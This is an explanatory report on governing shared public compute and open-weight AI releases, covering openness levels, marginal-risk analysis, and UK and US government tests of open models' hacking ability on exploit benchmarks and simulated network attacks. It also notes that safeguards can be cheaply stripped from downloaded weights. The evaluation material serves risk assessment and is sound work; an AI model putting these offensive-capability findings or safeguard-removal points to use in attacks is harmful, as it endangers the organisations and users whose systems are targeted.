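# Governing shared compute access and publicly released model weights

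## What shared compute and open weights are, and how control over them differs

Artificial intelligence (AI) models need large amounts of computing power, and once trained they exist as files that anyone can copy. Governments in the United States, Europe, China, India and elsewhere pay for AI computing capacity and divide it among researchers, companies and public bodies. Developers such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have released trained models online for anyone to download. Both practices widen access to a technology that can do serious harm as well as good, but they leave providers with very different means of control. The operator of a computing pool can end a user's access even in the middle of a job, while a developer cannot take back a model it has published.

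### Training, adapting and running a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as the three technical inputs to AI. Compute here means specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the software, networks and buildings that keep them working. Skilled people have to combine the three inputs, and how much of each a project needs depends on its stage.

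Training comes first and costs the most. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Those strengths, called weights, are a very long list of numbers that store what the model has learned. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

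Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A 2023 US executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Shared compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 28 million hours at full speed to reach the order's threshold, so a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would provide less than 1/2,000 of the computation required. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but a user can do a good deal with an existing one.

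The usual way to do so is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. It generally takes moderate compute and a lot of human labour, but sometimes little of either. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. Fine-tuning can teach a model to draft medical notes, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

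Running a finished model (inference) takes little compute for one copy and much more for many users. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought a single copy of a large model might need a few dozen chips; small models fit on a phone. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, which is why most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. Later stages also require less skill. Training a leading model takes a large specialist team, fine-tuning takes some competence, and using a hosted chatbot takes only the ability to type. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives others the result of the most expensive stage, so they only have to pay for the cheaper ones.

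### Degrees of openness

The models in question are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. They are also dual-use, meaning the same ability serves both good and bad ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps maintainers patch them but also helps intruders exploit them.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of access to a model. At the first, nobody outside the developer can use it. At the second, people use it through an app or website. At the third, customers' software sends it requests through a programming interface, and at the fourth, customers can fine-tune it through an interface without having a copy of it. The second to fourth degrees are known as structured access, and the operator of the interface decides what passes through it. At the fifth, the developer publishes the weights, which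 makes the model open-weight. The sixth adds the training data and code under a licence that restricts use, and the seventh removes the restriction.

"Open source" properly belongs near that far end. In ordinary software the phrase promises that anyone may inspect, change and pass on the code from which the program is built. Weights alone permit much of this, but they do not reveal what data went into the model or allow anyone to repeat the training. Usage is loose all the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the best-known definition, asks for. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, proposed four labels to clear up the confusion:

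- open source AI with open data (weights, code and full training data);
- open source AI (the same, but with a description of any data that the developer cannot legally or technically share);
- open weights AI (weights and the code to run them, under a licence without restrictions on use);
- weights available AI (the same files, under a licence that restricts use).

The difference between the last two labels matters less for misuse than it appears, because a licence only restrains people who care about breaking it. What a hostile user can do changes at the fifth of the seven steps, when the weights leave the developer's machines. Data and code mainly help people who want to study or rebuild the model.

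A single scale also leaves out some of a developer's options. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into which parts of a model are offered, what people may do with them, and who those people are. A developer can give a government laboratory the full weights while giving the public a chat window. Most argument about openness concerns the public, and Kembery and colleagues think these other combinations have been neglected.

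### What sharing is for

*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) uses "public compute" for policies that spend public funds to give particular groups access to computing. Some states own the machines, while others rent them from private firms or hand out vouchers, which cover 40 to 50% of the cost in several Chinese cities. Below, "public compute pool" means any computing capacity that a public body pays for or arranges and that admitted users share.

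The main case for these pools is that private firms hold most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues note that academic computing has not kept pace and that many professors have moved to industry, which leaves fewer people to train doctoral students, work on problems without a market, or check what companies claim about their models. Governments also want to improve national competitiveness, and the two aims can conflict. Davies and Vipra warn of "value capture", in which public money ends up mostly benefiting large private companies. Their interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts also suggest that most researchers and start-ups want a small cluster of GPUs, good software and some help, rather than the flagship machines.

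Open weights have a longer list of claimed benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, groups them under outside scrutiny, research, wider use and the spread of power. Some of these benefits depend on having the weights. Certain research into how models work requires direct access to them, and a hospital that may not send records to another company can run a downloaded model on its own premises. Developers with the weights can also adapt a model to local languages. In late 2025, Singapore released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's open Qwen model.

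Open models perform well enough for these differences in control to matter. Mozilla puts the best of them about four months behind the best closed ones. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that more than half of commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes research in which closed models cost users six times as much on average and accounted for about 80% of usage, although open models reached about 90% of their performance at release. The researchers estimate that a better allocation would save about $25 billion a year. That estimate assumes that buyers get little extra for the higher price, which is hard to know from outside.

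The evidence on growth is weaker. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, compared 33 countries and found that those with more open-source AI activity also grew faster, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The OECD measured that activity by contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. A strong technology sector could produce both the contributions and the growth.

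### Five differences in control

| | Shared compute | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone exclude a user? | Yes: the operator decides whose jobs run | Hardly: a licence can forbid, but any copy will run |
| Can anyone measure use? | Yes, in GPU-hours or FLOP for each account | Downloads only, and only on sites that count them |
| Can anyone withdraw access? | Yes, even halfway through a project | No: a site can delete its own copy, not the others |
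| Can users copy the good? | No: a chip busy with one job is not free for another | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Can the operator see what users do? | In outline | No, once people run the model on their own machines |

Most of the left-hand column follows from chips being physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can at least unplug it. Weights, by contrast, are information. Sastry and colleagues compare the difficulty of restricting AI algorithms and models with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.

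In July 2026, three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot still planned to publish the model's weights within days, which would let others run it on their own chips. In November it published the weights of a later version, K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by number of parameters according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites a count by China's industry ministry of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models. That count doesn't show how many people used the models or what they did with them.

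Operators of shared compute can see only part of what their users do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies that rent out compute can learn about their customers. Billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to distinguish training from inference and to calculate the total compute a job uses. To learn what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the provider needs the customer's code and data. The paper focuses on the very largest training runs. The operator of a public pool can observe the same things, but most of the pool's jobs are small, and a harmful fine-tuning run may look just like a harmless one from the outside.

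These differences determine when governance can be effective. The operator of a compute pool can begin with a small grant, monitor its use, ask questions and stop access, so mistakes in admitting users can be corrected. A developer about to publish weights makes one decision that has to hold for every later user and every later technique for altering the model. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Testing should therefore come before publication, as should staged release, in which a developer opens a model to successively larger groups. Models offered through an interface resemble shared compute in this respect because they run on machines the operator controls. The operator can bar an account or repair a flaw for everyone at once.

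Control over shared compute and control over open weights are not completely separate. A user who trains or fine-tunes a model in a public pool can take a copy of the weights, and closing the account afterwards does not affect that copy. Sometimes release is the aim, as when a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released the weights, data and code. Published weights also need chips to run. The largest open models take substantial hardware and expertise to run or fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. Firms that rent out compute therefore keep some control over the use of the largest open models, but almost none over models small enough to run on a laptop.

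### Who can see and stop what

Between the public budget and the person at the keyboard stand several parties, and one organisation may play more than one of these parts.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Funder (a ministry or research council) | Applications, and whatever reports its terms require | Future money; grants that break the terms |
| Pool operator | Identity, amount of compute, rough type of job | Any job or account in the pool |
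| Developer | Training data, test results, the model before release | Publication; afterwards, only its own hosted service |
| Hosting platform | Uploads and downloads; if it also runs models, its customers' accounts and traffic | Its own copies and its own service |
| Adapter (makes a derivative model by altering the weights) | Its own data and changes | Release of its own version |
| Deployer (builds a product on a model) | Its users' requests and the model's answers | Requests, answers and accounts in its product |
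| User | Their own use | Their own use |

The developer's row changes most when the weights are published. The developer, who until then knew more about the model than anyone and could stop all use of it, can no longer see who uses it or make anyone install a correction. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub have some control because they can remove the weights from their sites. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal is a real barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is adapter, deployer and user at once, and nobody else in the table sees what they do with the model.

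Control is also possible outside the chain. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argued early for acting downstream of the model. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, whichever model helped design the DNA.

Anyone who designs rules for shared compute or open weights has to decide who gets access, who must check what, and who pays for harm. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a compute pool that admits almost anyone needs closer monitoring than one that admits a few known laboratories. Kembery and colleagues list delayed safety research and concentrated power among the harms of too little access. A duty to check makes sense only for a party that can see what it is supposed to check. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies of their weights, so a rule requiring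 them to do so would be unworkable.

Payment for harm is the least settled of the three. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies another developer's model to do damage. Stanford HAI objected in 2023 that making developers liable for whatever their models and derivatives produce would burden open developers most, because users can alter an open model to generate illegal material. But whoever removed the safeguards may be anonymous, abroad or without money, and if the developer does not pay either, the victim bears the loss.

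## How much risk an open release adds

Almost any capable model can help someone do harm, but so can a search engine or a textbook. Judging a release therefore means asking how much more harm people can do with the weights than without them. This difference is usually called marginal risk. Its size depends heavily on whether people would otherwise have only older tools, would have closed models that refuse some requests, or would in many cases already have an open model released the month before.

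### The steps of the analysis

As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts, the Stanford HAI brief of 2023 invited practitioners to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into six steps, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

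1. Name the threat: who would attack, with what resources, and how. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since finding flaws and writing malware are different threats.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against abuse images).
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds to the existing risk, given those defences.
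5. Estimate how hard the addition would be to defend against, bearing in mind that defenders can use the model too.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A language model may give accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen, but it adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The threat also has to be specific enough to test. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides an attack on a computer system into seven stages and assesses what AI adds at each. This is useful because a model can greatly speed up one stage and still leave the attacker stuck at the next.

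The evidence was thin in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations in 2026 still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

The framework isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. Its designers acknowledge that it has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

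### A worked example: security fixes in Firefox

The Firefox browser's developers work in public, so outsiders can sometimes see a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test of what an attacker could do in that interval. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

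The threat is therefore a criminal with a modest budget who attacks people before their browsers update. The victim has to click once. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Firefox has over 200 million users.

Some of this risk existed already, because skilled people could study fixes to build exploits before AI could, and closed models are better at it than open ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a benchmark called ExploitBench. It gives a model a vulnerable version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the fix, and scores how powerful an exploit the model builds. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an earlier GLM version scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards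 off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on.

Existing defences include layered protection, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and bounties for people who report flaws, but fast updates matter most here. The open model makes the work cheap and leaves nobody who could notice it and stop it. Measuring the added risk would also require knowing what the same criminal would have paid a human specialist, or how often a closed model with its safeguards on would have refused.

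Browser makers could defend themselves by shipping updates sooner or by keeping fixes private for longer. Either way, the burden falls on the browser's maker and its users, not the model's developer. Small software projects with the same gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, but fewer staff, would find this harder. The main uncertainty is whether criminals will do what the model did in a controlled test. On this evidence, the marginal risk is real but its size is unknown, and it is probably greatest for software that updates slowly.

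This result is less reassuring than the one Kapoor and colleagues reached in 2024, when they assessed the use of AI to find software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models low and knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with them. They said they were assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The second assumption looks much weaker now. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In its account of Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to.

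### How far open models trail in hacking

If the risk of an open release is measured against closed models, it matters how long open models take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the lag at four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, had put it at six to ten months.

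AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, either of which may be the best open-weight model at hacking, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. The first test had 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw or attacking a cipher. Eighteen tasks were at the level of a technical person with little security experience, 25 were for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 were for someone with three to ten years, and eight were for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

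The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs, starting with a foothold inside the network.

| Test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
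| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the network for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

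The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one full-length Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, though that helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' services, so real costs may differ.

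AISI lists several other limits. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so the seven-month figure is the weaker of the two. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results apply only to hacking, and AISI could not predict from them whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

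Other measurements suggest that the lag is uncertain by a couple of months and evidently depends on the choice of tests. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. For general ability, Epoch AI's average since January 2026 matches Mozilla's figure of about four months. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which trailed by about four months in hacking and six overall.

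### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. A hacking ability that first appears in a closed model, where the developer can still block misuse, will probably reach an open model some months later. During those months, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws that the open one will later expose.

This period can be shorter in practice for two reasons. Not all defenders get access to the closed model. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Defenders also need time to fix a flaw after they find it. Four months may be plenty for a cloud company that updates its software daily, but it could be too short for a hospital with old equipment to do much.

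### Kimi K3 and its successor

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the best closed models and ahead of GLM-5.2.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

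UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model was a more reliable attacker than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

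These results support opposite conclusions about marginal risk, depending on which model Kimi K3 is compared with. It adds no risk compared with the best closed models, which are better at attacks. But it gets six steps further into a company's network than GLM-5.2, previously the best model whose use nobody could cut off. The comparison with closed models is relevant only to attackers who can get past their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards fail too. However, the closed models were tested with safeguards switched off, so their scores overstate what an ordinary criminal could do with them. For most attackers, the comparison with GLM-5.2 is probably more accurate.

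Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The model was still a capable attacker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than "The Last Ones". Mythos 5 is a closed model from June, so open models still lag closed ones by roughly the same time, while ability has risen.

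Martin reports that on the easiest of these networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks again had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

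Neither model solved the third network, Zero Energy, which has no planted way in. Two closed OpenAI models had just solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking disabled, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

### Biological weapons

Much less is known about the added risk in biology, and the lag in hacking can't be used to estimate it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that compared language models with ordinary internet access. Neither found that the models significantly improved access to the information an attacker would need. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to make and handle the pathogen. If so, the better defences are at later stages, such as screening orders for DNA.

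Those studies concern models now more than two years old. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 had scored 91% on a test of graduate-level science questions, where three leading US models scored between 91% and 96%. CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, so CAISI regards such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

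None of this shows that GLM-5.2 would help someone build a weapon. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a long, confident mistake would have counted as a detailed answer. The missing evidence is a comparison between people with a current open model and similar people with only the internet, preferably on practical work as well as questions.

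Developers have to decide without that comparison whether to release a model's weights. Requiring evidence of added risk before holding back a useful model is a poor rule for biology, because the first clear evidence might be an outbreak and the developer could not withdraw the weights afterwards. The rule is reasonable where mistakes are small and visible.

### Recorded misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open models involves sexual images made without the subject's consent. People were already making such images before these models existed, first with photo-editing software and then with simple machine learning. One service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open models considerable. Users had made vast numbers of images with them, including images of particular people,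 and needed little skill once someone else had adapted a model for the purpose. In several cases, the images had harmed real people.

That verdict carries extra weight because some of the people who reached it worked for organisations that release or distribute open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They also thought the harm was hard to defend against, because the models run on a phone or laptop and better safeguards in future models won't affect the ones people already have. Acting against the images themselves and the sites that distribute specially adapted models is more practical. The nonprofit Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. Kapoor and colleagues also worried that the volume of child sexual abuse images could overwhelm the police.

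Recorded hacking with open models is harder to find. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a May report from Google about criminals who were preparing a mass attack with a previously unknown exploit. Google was highly confident that they had developed the exploit with AI, but this does not show that they used an open-weight model. RUSI urged Britain to clarify its investigatory powers before criminal use becomes routine, which suggests that it was not yet routine.

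A short list of known incidents is weak evidence that open models add little risk. The operator of a closed model can search its logs for misuse and report what it finds. Downloaded models leave no such logs, and an investigator who recovers malware may not be able to tell which model helped write it. Sexual images are easier to discover because people circulate them, so the record is likely to understate hacking more than image abuse.

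### What defenders gain

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The networking company Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

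The safety campaigner Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so the same tool helps the gang sooner. The argument is strong for organisations that are slow to update their systems, but weaker for large software companies and hosting platforms, which can repair a flaw once for all their customers.

The benefit of open weights to defenders should also be measured against what closed models could offer. Kapoor and colleagues describe language models that widen the coverage of automated bug-hunting tools and explain what suspicious files do, but a closed model could do much of this too. Open weights add a narrower benefit by letting a company under attack keep its logs to itself and rely on the model staying available. Nobody has quantified that benefit as AISI has quantified the lag, so claims that openness favours defenders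 overall rest on examples.

### Do small increments add up?

One objection to marginal analysis is that small increases in risk can add up, even if each release is assessed correctly. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises expected harm by no more than 5% above the level from what is already available. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise expected harm by 63%, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

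Openly released models got better at attacking computer networks between June and November 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, got about a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. In July, Kimi K3 got just over halfway on average. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which sometimes completed attacks on better protected networks. One could have defended each release as a modest step beyond the last and as no advance on the closed models of the day.

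There are two good replies. First, defences also improve, so harm need not build up if people repair their systems between releases. This holds only where defences keep up with the releases. Second, a developer who holds back achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model a few weeks later. This is often true for one developer, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. The argument is much less persuasive for governments, which can make rules for many developers at once, although one country's rules won't bind developers in another.

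The objection therefore holds against a rule based only on the risk added by the latest release. An evaluator can answer it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2024, and repeating the comparison later. Tse and colleagues propose agreed triggers for new evaluations, because jailbreaks and further fine-tuning after release can change how much harm a model makes possible.

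They also want the closest scrutiny for open models that exceed the closed frontier. That could miss the gradual build-up, because an open model that stays five months behind never exceeds the frontier, even if the frontier of five months ago was already dangerous. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the closed frontier models of late 2026 sometime in 2027. Those closed models include the two that broke into Zero Energy.

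## Who is admitted to public compute pools, and on what terms

The largest open-weight models need more chips than most people own, and a public compute pool is one of the few places to get access to them cheaply. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India each have a pool with published admission rules. Those rules deal mostly with scarcity and national benefit, and much less with who might do harm.

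### The American, European, British and Indian pools

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It uses machines that belong to others, with federal laboratories contributing supercomputer time and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donating cloud credits (Nagar and Eaves, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, 2025). Under the pilot's general requirements, a project or course must have an AI component, and every user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). Users must be citizens only if the rules for a particular machine require it. Applicants write fewer than three pages, at least two reviewers read each proposal, and decisions come monthly. The general requirements do not list forbidden uses.

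Access to the NAIRR Pilot is free, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a university guide. Newcomers can start with a small project to test their code. In 2024, the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, but the whole pool is small. Nagar and Eaves put it at about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 and thought this was too few for the country's researchers. The National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, is turning the pilot into a permanent service. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes a $35 million award for this.

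The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, whose AI Factories combine these machines with support staff. According to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from the operators of Finland's LUMI supercomputer, small AI firms get computing time free and other companies pay for what they use. Scientists and public bodies get free time through a separate route. In its *FAQs*, the Joint Undertaking asks users to acknowledge the machines in publications, help publicise results and submit a final report. Any further conditions depend on the access call.

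EuroHPC JU controls 35 to 50% of each machine's time, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The industry association Adra (2025) reports that up to 30% of that share is for industrial innovation, so small firms can get at most 15% of a machine by this route. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) puts the machines' combined speed at about 900 petaflops (9 × 10^17 operations a second), with an expected rise to about two exaflops in 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects to select up to seven larger facilities, called "AI Gigafactories", in early 2027.

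Projects using the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. AIRR consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from UKRI, the state research funder. A second machine, Zenith, entered service in Cambridge in August 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart* shows that 32 of its 72 nodes (256 chips) are for AIRR.

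British users pay nothing, but subsidy law caps the share of a firm's project costs that free compute may cover. The cap is 70% for industrial research by a small firm, so a firm that receives compute worth £70,000 has to spend at least £30,000 of other money on the project. For work closer to a product, the cap falls to 45% for small firms and 25% for large ones.

Isambard-AI also has the most detailed list of barred uses. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars users from working outside the scope of their award, breaking the law, sending spam or mining cryptocurrency for gain. Serious breaches can end their access. The list doesn't include any AI-specific misuse, such as stripping the safeguards from a model. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* also rule out "any commercial use", which seems to conflict with a route that exists to help firms develop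 products. The terms are undated, so they may predate that route.

India's portal is a subsidised marketplace. Private cloud companies bid to supply chips, approved users choose among them, and the government pays part of the bill. AI Tech Connect, citing the government's press office, reports that the portal offers more than 38,000 chips. Universities, public agencies, researchers and firms can apply. IndiaAI, the agency in charge, requires start-ups to have official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. According to Davies and Vipra, users may not resell the compute.

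Indian prices are harder to establish. An answer in the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), gave an average of ₹115 per GPU-hour and a subsidy of up to 40%, so a user receiving the full subsidy would pay ₹69. Business Standard reported about ₹65 in mid-2026. Yet IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists a server with eight A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, at about ₹3,176 an hour on demand, or ₹397 per chip. The average probably covers prices that vary widely by chip and length of rental. Companies that train foundation models may pay nothing, because the subsidy for that purpose is 100%, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

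California's planned pool, CalCompute, is much less advanced than the others. Nagar and Eaves noted in August 2025 that the bill behind it, SB 53, gave no specifics and only set up a body to study the idea. The governor signed the bill that September, so the state has a legal basis for planning a pool, but the law contains no size tiers or admission rules.

| Route | GPU-hours per grant | How the operator chooses | Speed |
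|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | No fixed limit | Peer review | Monthly |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | Order of arrival, after basic checks | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | Order of arrival, after basic checks | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | Review of innovation and impact | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | Staff review, then partial lottery | About a month |
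| UK Rapid Access (small firms) | 20,000 | Staff review against three questions | Up to 2 weeks |
| UK AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Review by other applicants, then partial lottery | One round, closed July 2026 |
| UK Sovereign AI (start-ups) | Up to 1 million | Strategic value to the UK | Round closed |
| IndiaAI, small requests | Under 5,000 | Automatic approval | Monthly |
| IndiaAI, larger requests | 5,000 or more | Government committee | Varies |

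Demand for the larger grants far exceeds supply. The UK government's fund for AI start-ups received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU-hours if every chip ran nonstop for a year.

### Ways to ration scarce chips

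Expert review makes most sense for large grants, because a poor choice wastes far more than the reviewers' time. It tends to favour people who have done similar work. The UK's *AI open access call* (2026) lists previous use of GPU compute as a criterion, and IT4Innovations advises European applicants to show that their software already performs well. Review can also be slow. EuroHPC takes up to six months to award its largest scientific grants, and by then the model an applicant planned to study may be a generation old.

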